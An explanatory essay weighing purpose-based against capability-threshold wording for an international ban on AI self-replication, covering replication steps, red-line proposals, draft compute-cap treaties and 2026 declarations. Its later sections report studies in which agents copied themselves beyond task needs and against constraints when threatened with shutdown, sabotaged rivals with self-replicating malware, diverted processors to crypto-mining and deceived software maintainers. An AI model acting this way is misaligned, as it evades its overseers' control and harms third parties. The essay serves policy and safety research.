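# Two ways to word an international ban on AI self-replication: by purpose or by measured capability

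## What the two wordings forbid

An AI system replicates autonomously when it obtains computing resources and sets up working copies of itself on them without human help. A system that runs in many places at once is hard to switch off, and since 2024 groups of scientists have urged governments to prohibit such copying. No international ban is in force. A ban could forbid training aimed at autonomous replication (a purpose wording), or it could forbid producing any system whose measured ability to replicate exceeds a set level, whatever its developer intended (a threshold wording). A developer can break a threshold ban by accident, but a purpose ban is broken only on purpose, so an inspector has to find out what the developer was trying to do.

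### How an AI system copies itself

A language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots and agents, consists mainly of its weights, which are numbers set in training and stored in files that can exceed a hundred gigabytes. The weights do nothing until a computer with enough memory loads and runs them. To act in the world, the model also needs a harness, which is software that gives it tools and memory and runs it in a loop. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) define copying in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* as the transfer of weights, harness and prompts together.

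The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* divides the process into four steps, which the institute, a government body, tests separately:

- The system obtains its own weights. A company guards these files if the model is proprietary. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download, run and alter them, and this step costs nothing.
- It obtains computing power, either by paying for it, which can mean passing a cloud provider's identity checks, or by breaking into someone else's machine.
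- It replicates onto that machine. It moves the files across, installs the software that runs the model and checks that the copy answers.
- The copy persists, which means that it keeps its access to the machine when the owner or the provider might cut it off.

In 2025 the best models handled simplified versions of the early steps well but struggled with the later ones. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), an article from the AI company Anthropic, reports that by October 2026 the stronger models could complete the whole sequence in simplified tests. Anthropic had removed some security steps for those tests (Deccan Chronicle, *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns*, 2026).

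Definitions of self-replication differ on borderline cases, and those differences would carry over into a treaty. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) uses the broader term "autonomous replication and adaptation", which also requires a system to make money and to change strategy when one fails. It deliberately excludes the theft of weights, so that the measure still bounds the risk after someone has leaked or stolen them. Definitions can also differ on what counts as a system copying "itself". Air and colleagues could not give Claude or GPT models access to their own weights, so they had those models install copies of Qwen, an open-weight model. A strict definition would not count this as replication. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, uses the looser phrase "copies or variants", which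 might cover it.

Copies are hard to shut down because each one carries its own weights and can run without the machine it came from, so defenders have to disable all of them. A replicating agent leaves traces, such as large file transfers and unusual load on graphics processors, but firms that work with AI produce the same traces every day. The agents that Air and colleagues tested also varied their transfer methods and file layouts from run to run. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, which Air and colleagues compare with a median of 10 days for a company to detect an intrusion, a figure from the security firm Mandiant. Individual agents fail often, but in the laboratory network of *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) the surviving copies kept trying.

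It is less certain how far this applies to the open internet. The replicators in the experiments by Air and colleagues needed servers with large graphics processors, and the researchers think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is probably finding such servers that are both reachable and vulnerable. That bottleneck may not last long, since Zhou and Freeman judge that small models may be months away from replicating on cheap connected devices, such as off-brand Android TV boxes, which have no central point to shut off. They expect such a replicator to be slow, taking days to double in number.

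Even slow doubling can produce many copies. If the number of copies doubled every three days (an invented figure), one copy would become about a thousand in a month. Defenders who cleaned up once per doubling would have to remove more than half of the copies each time to shrink the population.

The evaluation group METR judged that agents of February and March 2026 could not have kept a large rogue deployment running against a company's determined effort to shut it down, according to Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*. METR warned that this could change rapidly. Its judgement also applies only to a company that is looking for the agents and gives the search high priority. A government facing infected television boxes in thousands of homes is in a harder position.

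### Capability and propensity

A system's capability to replicate is distinct from its propensity to do so. Capability is what a system can do if it tries, which *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes to mean that it would reliably succeed. Propensity is how readily a system attempts something without anyone telling it to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds a third condition for a loss of control, an environment that gives the system the opportunity. An agent with access to cloud servers has that opportunity, while a customer-service chatbot mostly does not.

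Capability and propensity diverge in practice. The UK AI Security Institute saw scores on its replication tasks rise steeply between 2023 and 2025, but saw no model try to replicate spontaneously. *PropensityBench* (2025), a set of tests whose domains include self-proliferation, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's general ability and its safety score. A low propensity today also does not guarantee a low propensity later, because unsafe tendencies can emerge without anyone teaching them, as the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) warns.

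Threshold wording concerns capability alone. A system that has never tried to copy itself still crosses the threshold if it succeeds when testers tell it to. Drafting the rule this way makes sense because propensity is easy to change. Anyone who has an open-weight model can remove its safety training by training it further, and sometimes a different prompt is enough. Air and colleagues found that Qwen models often refused to break into a machine, but that presenting the task as a hacking contest or a safety evaluation could overcome the refusals. The drawback is that the rule also covers capable systems that would never have caused trouble.

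A purpose clause refers to the purpose of the people who train the system. If a model starts copying itself against its developer's wishes, it has a worrying propensity, but nobody has breached the clause.

### Two model clauses

The two clauses below are illustrations. Neither comes from an actual proposal, and a real treaty would surround them with definitions and exceptions.

A ban worded by purpose might read, "No party shall train an AI system, or allow anyone under its jurisdiction to train one, with the aim that the system replicate autonomously."

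> Threshold wording (illustration): No party shall produce, or allow anyone under its jurisdiction to produce, an AI system that scores above level L on the replication evaluation in Annex A.

| | Purpose wording | Threshold wording |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | States directly; developers through national law | States directly; developers through national law |
| Forbidden act | Training | Producing a system |
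| Mental state or measurement | Someone aims at replication | A score above L; aims are irrelevant |
| Moment of breach | Training with that aim begins | A system above L comes into existence |
| What an inspector must prove | That the training took place, and what it was for | That the system exceeds L under the conditions in Annex A, and who produced it |

International law does not require the mental element that the purpose clause adds. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that codifies international law, says in its commentary on state responsibility that only a state's act matters, whatever the state intended, unless the obligation itself requires a mental element. The case-law site IHRDA reproduces the passage. Purpose wording therefore adds a burden of proof that drafters could have left out. According to the Commission, the content of each obligation also determines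 when inaction becomes a breach. Both model clauses contain the word "allow", but neither specifies whether a state is in breach as soon as it fails to supervise a laboratory or only once the laboratory does the forbidden thing.

Proving an aim is sometimes easy. If a training environment rewards a model each time a fresh copy of it starts on a new server, that is strong evidence of the aim, and plans and messages may complete the proof. Most cases would probably be less clear, because the tasks involved in replication are also ordinary work. A company might want a commercial agent to earn money, buy computing power, install software and recover from a failed approach. A developer could train a system to do all of these without ever thinking about copying, and end up with one that replicates easily, while complying with the purpose clause throughout.

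The experiments by Air and colleagues come close to this. They used general-purpose harnesses and did not fine-tune any model for replication, yet several of the models completed the process. It is hard to find a breach of the purpose clause here. As far as is publicly known, the developers had trained general models. The researchers did want replication, but they wrote a prompt rather than training a model. A broader clause could also cover prompting and deployment, which would include the researchers but not the developers. Covering the developers would require either a capability threshold or a foreseeability wording, which covers work reasonably expected to produce the capability, whatever its aim.

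Threshold wording covers systems that become able to self-replicate without anyone intending it. However, a developer cannot measure a system's capability until the system exists. The developer can extrapolate from earlier models, but it cannot be sure beforehand that a training run is lawful, and the first system to cross the threshold will do so before anyone knows. The clause can then require the developer to delete the system or lock it away, provided nobody has already published the weights. Some proposals avoid this problem by using a different trigger, such as the training compute in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), which a developer can calculate in advance but which is a weak indicator of the ability to self-replicate.

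Whether a system falls under the ban then depends on its result in a test, the trigger evaluation, and someone has to define what counts as success. Air and colleagues counted a run as successful once the copy answered requests, and they separately scored the harder task of getting the copy to make another copy. Their prompt also gave the agent its target's address, which a system outside the test would have to find for itself. The same model could be above the ban's capability level on one version of the test and below it on another.

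A model's measured capability also depends on its harness. The UK AI Security Institute found that in late 2024, the best outside harnesses raised average success on a set of software tasks by almost 40% over what the best models of the time achieved with a minimal harness. A threshold clause has to specify whether L applies to the model as its developer ships it or to the model with the best harness anyone can build.

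There is no settled method for choosing L. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the difficulty of determining what level would warrant mandatory measures as an evidence gap. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, describes its numerical limits as best guesses. Its annotations suggest that such details might belong outside the treaty text, as the details of inspections do under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Experts could then revise L without reopening the treaty, but the choice of L, which is the most contested decision, would also be less visible.

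Replication in a test is also stronger evidence than failure to replicate. A system that replicates under the conditions in the annex clearly has the capability. If it fails, it may be unable to do the task, or the testers may have put too little effort into elicitation, which means drawing out a system's full ability through prompts, tools and further training. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a joint research agenda, acknowledges that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) added that models can now often detect when they are being tested, which makes the results less trustworthy. Underperformance, a test score below true ability, can thus come from the developer, the tester or the model itself.

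An inspector can therefore prove a breach of the threshold clause more conclusively than a developer can prove compliance. Which side this disadvantages depends on who bears the burden of proof. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from a series of dialogues among AI scientists, would put the burden on developers, so an inconclusive test would count against them.

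### Three yardsticks

Enforceability is the chance that an outside body could detect a breach, prove it and trace it to whoever is responsible, early enough to act. Tracing belongs in the definition because governments may not act together without it. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior US officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and attribution emerged as a key need in shaping the international response. Timing belongs in the definition too, because even solid proof is much less useful if it arrives after the copies have spread.

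Evasion means how easily a party that wants the capability can get it despite the ban. Some evasion relies on concealment, but the rest is lawful, or at least arguably so, and good inspectors do little to prevent it. Under a purpose clause, a laboratory can describe replication training as training in server administration. Under a threshold clause, a developer can release a model just below L and leave others to write the better harness that raises it above L.

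A chilling effect occurs when people abandon lawful work because they fear that a rule might cover it. The most exposed work is research on agents that manage servers, move files and recover from errors without supervision, because those skills overlap heavily with replication. A separate problem is work that a rule does forbid, perhaps without its drafters noticing, such as some forms of elicitation. To find out the most that a model can do, testers may fine-tune it on replication tasks, and Air and colleagues think that fine-tuning could plausibly have raised their success rates. The purpose clause as drafted above would treat this as training aimed at autonomous replication, so without an exception for research, it would outlaw the most thorough version of the test on which the threshold clause depends.

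### Five hypothetical situations

The situations below are invented, and each puts pressure on a different part of the two clauses.

1. *The secret programme.* A government laboratory trains a model to copy itself across networks and files the project under server maintenance. The training tasks reward the model whenever a new copy starts. A former employee tells foreign inspectors about the project at a stage when the model is still bad at the job and scores well below L.

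2. *The accidental crossing.* A company trains a general agent for software work. Replication appears nowhere in its plans, its training tasks or its staff's messages, and the company's own brief test before release showed nothing alarming. Several thousand customers are already using the agent when an outside tester, with more time and better tools, finds that it scores above L.

3. *The borrowed harness.* A developer publishes an open-weight model that scores far below L with the developer's own harness. Four months later a programmer in another country, who has never trained a model, releases a free harness for managing cloud servers. The two together exceed L. The developer cannot recall the weights, and neither of them had replication in mind.

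4. *The sealed laboratory.* Safety researchers want to learn what a replicating agent looks like to a network's defenders. They fine-tune a model to copy itself between machines that have no outside connection, and it soon scores above L. They plan to publish the warning signs and delete the model. Until they do, a working replicator sits on their disks, and a thief would need only the files.

5. *The hidden result.* A state's testing institute finds that a domestic developer's model exceeds L. Officials order a second test with a weaker harness and less time, and the state reports only the lower score. The weights stay on government servers. Foreign inspectors have the report, the annex that describes how the test should run, and no access to the model.

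## Red lines proposed since 2024

The best-known proposals to forbid self-replication are only a sentence or two long. Two published red lines explicitly cover self-replication, while two draft treaties on advanced AI cap computing power instead. None of the four matches either model clause. The governments that took up the subject in 2026 asked for thresholds and common tests but did not ban replication.

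### Four texts side by side

In March 2024 scientists from China and the West, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing for the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The first red line in the statement IDAIS published afterwards rules out any AI system that is "able to copy or improve itself" without a person's explicit approval and assistance. A second sentence extends this to creating new systems "of similar or greater abilities". The red line would probably not cover one borderline case, in which Air and colleagues had Claude and GPT models install Qwen, because the models neither copied themselves nor created anything new. It would cover an AI system that trained its own successor unaided.

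The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* followed in September 2025, during the United Nations General Assembly. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, manage the campaign, which cites nuclear, biological and chemical weapons treaties as precedents. More than 300 prominent figures have signed, including 15 Nobel Prize or Turing Award winners. The call asks governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026, but it does not mention replication.

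The Global Call for AI Red Lines includes self-replication only as an example, in the questions and answers on the campaign's website. The example covers both development and deployment, whereas the red line on weapons of mass destruction in the same list covers only deployment, and the one on cyberattacks covers only "uncontrolled release". The organisers add that the campaign endorses no specific red line and that the answers may not reflect every signatory's views, so signing the call does not amount to endorsing a ban on self-replication.

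The two draft treaties are much longer. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would ban AI systems that take more than a set amount of computation to develop. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which it defines as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Both measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs.

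| Text | Actor | Forbidden act | Trigger | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS | None named; the subject is "No AI system" | Being "able to copy or improve itself" | Ability, with no level or test | "explicit human approval and assistance" |
| *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA* (example on the site) | None named | "development and deployment" | Systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves" | "explicit human authorization" |
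| *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* | Each state party, for itself and everyone in its jurisdiction | Developing or deploying superintelligence, or seeking to; large training runs; banned research | 10^24 FLOP for a training run, 10^23 for further training of an existing model | Carve-outs, for instance for safety evaluations, by a two-thirds vote of the treaty's executive council |
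| Miotti | Each state party | "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" | 10^24 FLOP; separately, human-level AI and other "highly dangerous" systems, with no figure | None for particular work; an agency may lift the cap once it has evidence that such systems can be safe |

The actor column shows that the red lines are far from being law. A treaty binds states, which then bind developers, but a sentence about what no AI system should be able to do places a duty on nobody. The scientists in Beijing left duties to a second step. They wanted governments to register large models and training runs, and a country's access to world markets to depend on its rules passing an international audit.

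### Ability without a measure

"Able to" and "capable of" describe capability, so both red lines are closer to threshold wording than to purpose wording. However, neither includes the level L or the test in Annex A.

A red line that doesn't specify a level leaves unclear how often a system has to succeed before it counts as able to replicate. Suppose a model completes the whole replication sequence in 3 attempts out of 100 (an invented figure). Most people would call that unreliable, but if the attempts are independent, a model that tries 100 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, and one success leaves a second copy that can try too. So although it makes sense to equate ability with reliable success for most tasks, a much lower rate may be enough to cause the harm in the case of replication.

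The Beijing statement anticipated part of this problem. It called for methods to make the red lines testable before there was a meaningful risk of a system crossing them. It also included a red line on deception, under which no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its "likelihood or capability" to cross the others. "Likelihood" here corresponds to propensity. This red line protects the tests, because a model that can hide its ability from testers crosses it for that reason alone.

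The Global Call's organisers cite a 2024 Google DeepMind evaluation whose median forecast was that AI would be able to replicate and spread on the internet in 2027. By October 2026, before there was an agreed test for this capability, the stronger models could already complete the sequence in simplified tests, as Zhou and Freeman reported. Whether that makes them "capable of replicating" depends on how much the simplification matters, and neither red line includes a way to decide. On a strict reading, a ban worded this way would cover systems already in use on the day it took effect, including open-weight models that nobody can withdraw. Drafters would need to set L above the capability of today's systems or specify what happens to those systems.

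The wording also changes in retelling. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), an announcement by FAR.AI, whose Safe AI Forum hosted the Beijing meeting, summarises the statement as a call to prohibit the development of systems that can autonomously replicate, omitting the exception for human approval. The Global Call's website lists its replication example under "AI behaviors", which it glosses as "what the AI systems can do". That gloss describes capabilities rather than behaviours, so a clause drafted from it would create a different ban from one drafted from the heading.

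### A capable system that always asks

Suppose a company's agent can carry out every step of replication, but in every test it first stops and asks a person for permission. Both red lines, read literally, forbid this agent because they apply to any system that *could* copy itself without permission. The same file transfer works whether or not anyone approved it, so a system that can replicate with authorization can nearly always replicate without it. On this reading, the exception exempts almost no system that can replicate.

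Lawyers who interpret a treaty usually try to give every phrase some effect, so they would lean towards reading the red line as a rule about conduct, which forbids only systems that actually copy themselves without authorization. An agent that always asks first would then be lawful. But the ban would also depend on the agent's propensities. An inspector would have to judge whether it will keep asking in situations that no tester has tried, and models can often tell when they are being tested. If the model is open-weight, anyone can also train it to stop asking.

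Under an intermediate reading, a system's ability depends on the controls around it. If the agent cannot start a new server without a key that only a person holds, it is unable to replicate without authorization, however skilled it is. This reading seems the most workable of the three because inspectors can test the control directly by telling the agent to get around it and seeing whether it succeeds. It suits a company that runs a model on its own servers, but not open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one can leave the control out. It would therefore effectively ban publishing the weights of any model skilled enough to replicate.

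The Beijing wording is stricter than the Global Call's because it requires both approval and assistance. An agent might have permission to move itself to extra servers whenever traffic rises, and need no help to do it. The Global Call's exception might cover this agent because it has authorization, but the Beijing exception would not, because the agent acts without assistance. Assistance is also easier to test than approval, because testers can withhold help and watch whether the system gets stuck. The definition of autonomous replication used here, copying without human help, depends only on assistance.

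Neither red line specifies whose permission counts. A criminal who tells an agent to spread across other people's computers has given explicit human authorization. On the conduct reading, the exception would then excuse the agent's spread, which surely no one intended. A treaty could prevent this by requiring authorization from a licensed developer, or from the owner of each machine that receives a copy.

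It is also unclear whether a person who approves one copy has approved the ten more that copy might make. A developer could also write a standing permission into the agent's instructions, allowing it to set up whatever infrastructure it needs. A human has then given explicit permission, but nobody has considered any particular copy. An exception that accepts standing permissions would be easy to exploit, but requiring a new decision for each copy would burden ordinary cloud software, which starts and stops copies of programs all day.

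Deleting the exception would also do harm, mostly to research on agents. A laboratory that builds agents for server administration wants them to be able to move and restart themselves under supervision, and the exception is the only part of either red line that allows this. Researchers who study a replicating agent on isolated machines, as in the sealed laboratory above, also rely on the exception, since they approve every run. If the literal reading prevails, both groups will be in breach as soon as their system is capable enough. A cautious laboratory that cannot tell which reading its regulator will adopt may drop the work.

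### Computing power in place of replication

The draft treaties instead limit computation, measured in FLOP, which is easier to count. An inspector can check the FLOP a developer declares against the number of chips and how long they ran, without having to elicit a model's full capabilities or guess what its developer wanted.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* combines the two kinds of wording, defining the offence by purpose and treating the measured count as proof of that purpose. Its first article forbids states to "seek to develop" superintelligence, which would normally be hard to enforce. But the definitions presume that a developer who exceeds the treaty's limits without authorization was aiming to create superintelligence, and the definition gives the developer no means of rebutting this.

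A ban on self-replication could borrow the device by presuming, for example, that a developer who rewards a model in training for starting copies of itself aims at replication, unless the developer shows otherwise. That would help with a secret programme that records its work as server maintenance. It would not help with replication ability that emerges from general training, because there would be no such reward to trigger the presumption.

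The draft's limit on unmonitored chips also supports its limits on training, because a small hidden cluster would take a long time to train a large model. States must place any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) in a facility that inspectors monitor. The draft rates one H100 at 990 trillion operations a second, so 16 of them perform about 1.6 × 10^16. At full speed, the largest unmonitored cluster allowed would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, the point above which a state must report a training run before it starts, and two years to reach the ban at 10^24 FLOP.

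It is a fast way to teach an existing model to replicate. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations for each parameter of the model and each token, or word fragment, of training text. If a laboratory took an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters and trained it further on 100 million tokens about copying itself (both figures are invented), it would use:

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × 10^8 ≈ 1.9 × 10^19 FLOP

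That is about one five-hundredth of the reporting limit, and the hidden cluster could do it in 20 minutes at full speed. Real chips run slower than their rated speed, and training by trial and error would use more computation, but even a hundredfold increase would stay under 10^22. Training below that figure is free of oversight under the draft, so nobody would have to report training aimed at self-replication unless the treaty's agency treated the project as a step towards superintelligence.

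Miotti's treaty would ban possession and use as well as development. States would have to prohibit people from keeping any model that took more than 10^24 FLOP to build, even if it existed before the treaty. This would cover some of the models that could be turned into replicators. It would also cover large models that could never replicate, such as one that only predicts weather, and it would miss small replicators, such as those Zhou and Freeman expect on cheap television boxes. The computation needed to build such small models is likely to fall as methods improve.

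Miotti acknowledges this. The treaty text calls computing power an imperfect proxy for capability and requires states to review the cap at least once a year, because better algorithms and even new prompting techniques let developers get more capability from less computing power. *A Tentative Draft* allows quicker revision. When delay would pose a security risk, the head of the agency can change the limits immediately, and the change can stand for 30 days before the executive council has to approve it. A limit based on measured replication ability would need similar provisions for revision, since a better harness can quickly raise a model's score.

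*A Tentative Draft* would treat agent research unevenly. It restricts research that improves the methods for creating the most advanced models, including further training of a finished model, but exempts methods that leave a model's parameters unchanged, such as prompting. A team could therefore write a better harness for managing cloud servers without doing restricted research, even though the harness might be what enables an existing model to replicate. A team that found a better way to train models for the same work could need the agency's permission or face a ban. To enforce the restrictions, the agency could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside organisations, which would burden the people affected more than a replication test would. Each state must also set up a secure channel through which researchers can report restricted discoveries they made inadvertently.

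Both treaties also consider capability, but at a second stage. Between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, Miotti would require developers to show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits and predictions of dangerous capabilities, and states could still regulate by dangerous capability on their own. Under *A Tentative Draft*, the agency can pause a reported training run if monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". Both treaties thus use computing power to select systems for closer scrutiny, and something closer to a trigger evaluation to decide what happens to them. For replication, this makes more sense than a compute cap alone, provided that small models can be selected for testing in some other way.

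### Thresholds without a ban in 2026

In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland's office published on 21 September, national leaders ask companies for mandatory testing before deployment and governments for common standards and shared incident reports. They also ask United Nations members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

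The signatories at launch were leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, and the President of the European Commission. Neither the United States nor China was among them. Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries a day later in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

Under the call, crossing a threshold would lead to a meeting of states. The call does not ban self-replication or name a particular capability. A meeting is a much weaker response than declaring a breach, as the model clause would, but it may suit an uncertain measurement better, because a government might accept an inconclusive test as a reason to talk even if it would never accept one as proof of a violation. The meeting would also take place only after the threshold had been crossed, which is a serious drawback if the system's weights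 are already public.

Three days later, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect (2026) made a firmer request in their *Statement on RSI 2026*. They urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement (AI that improves itself) until developers can do it safely. They objected that companies now set, measure and judge their own limits, and wanted governments to turn those limits into a "common, independently verified threshold". Outside auditors would decide the scope of the tests. By 28 September, 22 organisations, including FAR.AI and the Future of Life Institute, and nine individuals had signed.

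The threshold requested in the September statement would cover self-improvement but not copying. The Beijing statement and the Global Call's example had both put the two in a single red line, and two of the three groups behind the September statement also run the Global Call. Copying and self-improvement can happen separately. A small model that spreads across television boxes may never improve, and a company's model can help design its successor without leaving the company's servers. The Beijing dialogues have changed their emphasis too. At their 2026 London meeting, the scientists concentrated on AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, with loss of control among the broader challenges ahead, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

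The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November, dealt with testing. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), on Government.nl, the signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating advanced models for risks including loss of control. They also agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. A threshold ban would need this groundwork, because a level L means little if two institutes measure it with different tests. The declaration sets no such level, and Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that it contains no shared risk limits of any kind. CeSIA complained that it was too weak.

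The list of signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies, and says that the declaration remains open to new endorsements. The Dutch government's list of 10 November adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, making nine countries, and omits the Japanese firm Sakana AI, leaving nine companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI are on both lists. The United States took part in the discussions but did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) refer to urgent results in "risk management and verification", while the Canadian text refers only to results in risk management.

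In the declaration, governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. These would help to enforce a purpose ban, because the employees who worked on a training run are the people most likely to know what it was for. The commitment closest to the danger of replication is the developers' promise to build in ways of halting their models, even while a model is still in training or only staff are using it. But this promise covers only operations "within their control", which excludes a copy that has set itself up on a stranger's server.

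## Replication behaviour that nobody trained for

The main objection to wording the ban by purpose is that a system may replicate without anyone intending it to. It could gain the ability as a by-product of general training, or start copying itself in the middle of an ordinary task. The evidence for unintended ability mostly concerns hacking and server administration. The evidence for unintended behaviour is more varied, and much of it involves conduct other than replication.

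### Ability as a by-product

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at breaking into software, which is one way for an agent to obtain computing power. An earlier model, Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in Firefox into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to do this. They attribute the skill to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and note that the same improvements made the model better at repairing flaws.

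A blog post, *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), questions this account and suggests that the gains came from explicit reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. This is only a suspicion, but Carlini and colleagues work for the developer, and a developer under a purpose ban would have good reason to describe a forbidden skill as a by-product. Seeing the training tasks and rewards would probably settle the question, but outsiders do not have access to them.

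The evidence on replication itself is consistent with Anthropic's account. In experiments by Air and colleagues, success rates rose steeply from one generation of general models to the next. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) put models in charge of a service on a cluster of computers and counted how often they copied themselves to keep it running. When the service was overloaded, the smallest Llama 3.1 model never copied itself, while the largest did in 80% of trials. Within Qwen 2.5, the rate rose from zero to 100%.

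Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, never copied itself in that test either, so size doesn't fully explain the results. The test also doesn't separate ability from inclination, because a model that makes no copy may be unable to or may just not attempt it. Still, no developer is known to have trained these models to replicate, and it would be surprising if all of them had done so secretly.

### Behaviour that no instruction asked for

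Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, a post from 13 August 2026, contains the most striking case. Researchers started three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine, and asked each to rewrite the same server program, stored on a fourth machine, in a different programming language. The agents did not know at first that the others existed, and the task as Anthropic describes it contained nothing about rivals, sabotage or malware. The researchers ran 120 episodes per model and watched each for four hours.

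All the models soon assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage one another, using what Anthropic calls "increasingly aggressive, self-replicating malware". Some agents shut the rest out of the machine, and some gave up. Others realised that their instructions conflicted, apologised, cleaned up their malicious code and asked for a human to intervene.

Anthropic reports how the episodes ended, but not how many of them involved self-replicating malware. Runs with Mythos 5, a later model than Mythos Preview, ended in a truce 98% of the time. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In some Mythos runs, one agent locked out the others before they made peace, so a truce doesn't mean the whole run was peaceful. The study therefore supports the claim that replication behaviour occurs across several models, but doesn't show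 how often.

The malware copied itself but not the model's weights, so this was not autonomous replication, and neither wording of the ban would cover it. It is relevant because the agents used self-copying software as a tactic in a dispute over a coding task, though nobody had asked them to.

Zhang and colleagues came closer to replication of the model itself. Their agents ran on Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines and starts or stops copies of them as needed. In one setting, requests piled up and the agent had to bring its load back to a healthy level. In the other, an automated process kept shutting down copies of the service, and the agent had to keep it available. Both prompts deliberately left out any mention of replication. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from the same Shanghai laboratory, describes the aim as finding out whether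 an agent forms the intention to replicate from the state of the system. The laboratory's follow-up, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), also includes the threat of termination.

Air and colleagues cite the result as over half of the models attempting to replicate, but Zhang and colleagues were counting something narrower. Their "over 50%" refers to a tendency towards uncontrolled replication, which they measure by whether an agent makes more copies than its task requires. They tested 21 models, counting versions with and without step-by-step reasoning separately, in ten trials per setting. Their results tables give these totals:

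| Number of models, out of 21, that did this in at least one trial | Overloaded service | Threat of termination |
|---|---|---|
| Made a copy | 18 | 18 |
| Made more copies than the task required | 14 | 11 |

The attempts alone are weak evidence of unintended behaviour because the tasks called for copying. The first required an agent to run at least three copies, and the second required it to set up a separate deployment that the shutdowns would not reach. A human engineer might well do the same. The excess copies are better evidence. Claude Sonnet 4 made no excess copies when the service was overloaded, but made too many copies in nine trials out of ten when threatened with termination.

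The best evidence comes from a variant of the first task that forbade agents from using or interfering with any cluster resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying itself completely, and OpenAI's o4-mini dropped from nine of ten trials to two. Qwen3-32b, without step-by-step reasoning, still copied itself in nine. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in all ten according to the results table, although the paper's text says the Claude models stopped replicating entirely. When the researchers added that failure would mean shutdown, o4-mini copied itself in three trials. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a sign that self-preservation can override constraints, but the difference is only one trial.

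Replication was also easy in this experiment. The agents already had permission to manage the cluster, so they didn't need to obtain computing power from anyone. The closed models copied only their agent software and settings. Their copies still used the original model over the internet and would stop working as soon as the developer cut off access.

*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper on the training of an agent model called ROME, describes an incident that nobody had staged. While the model was practising tasks on Alibaba's cloud, a firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. The team first suspected a configuration error or an intruder, but the alerts kept returning. When the team compared the times of the alerts with its training logs, it found that the agent had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside machine and diverted graphics processors to mining cryptocurrency.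 The agent had not been prompted to do either, and its tasks did not require it. ROME did not copy itself, but it used computing power without authorisation, which is uncomfortably close to an early step of replication.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar surprise in July 2026, again without any replication. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations on the internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceived its maintainers. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

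Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone or forbidden them from doing so. AISI had given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise within the rules. The faulty prompt doesn't explain all the misbehaviour, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

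### From test runs to deployed agents

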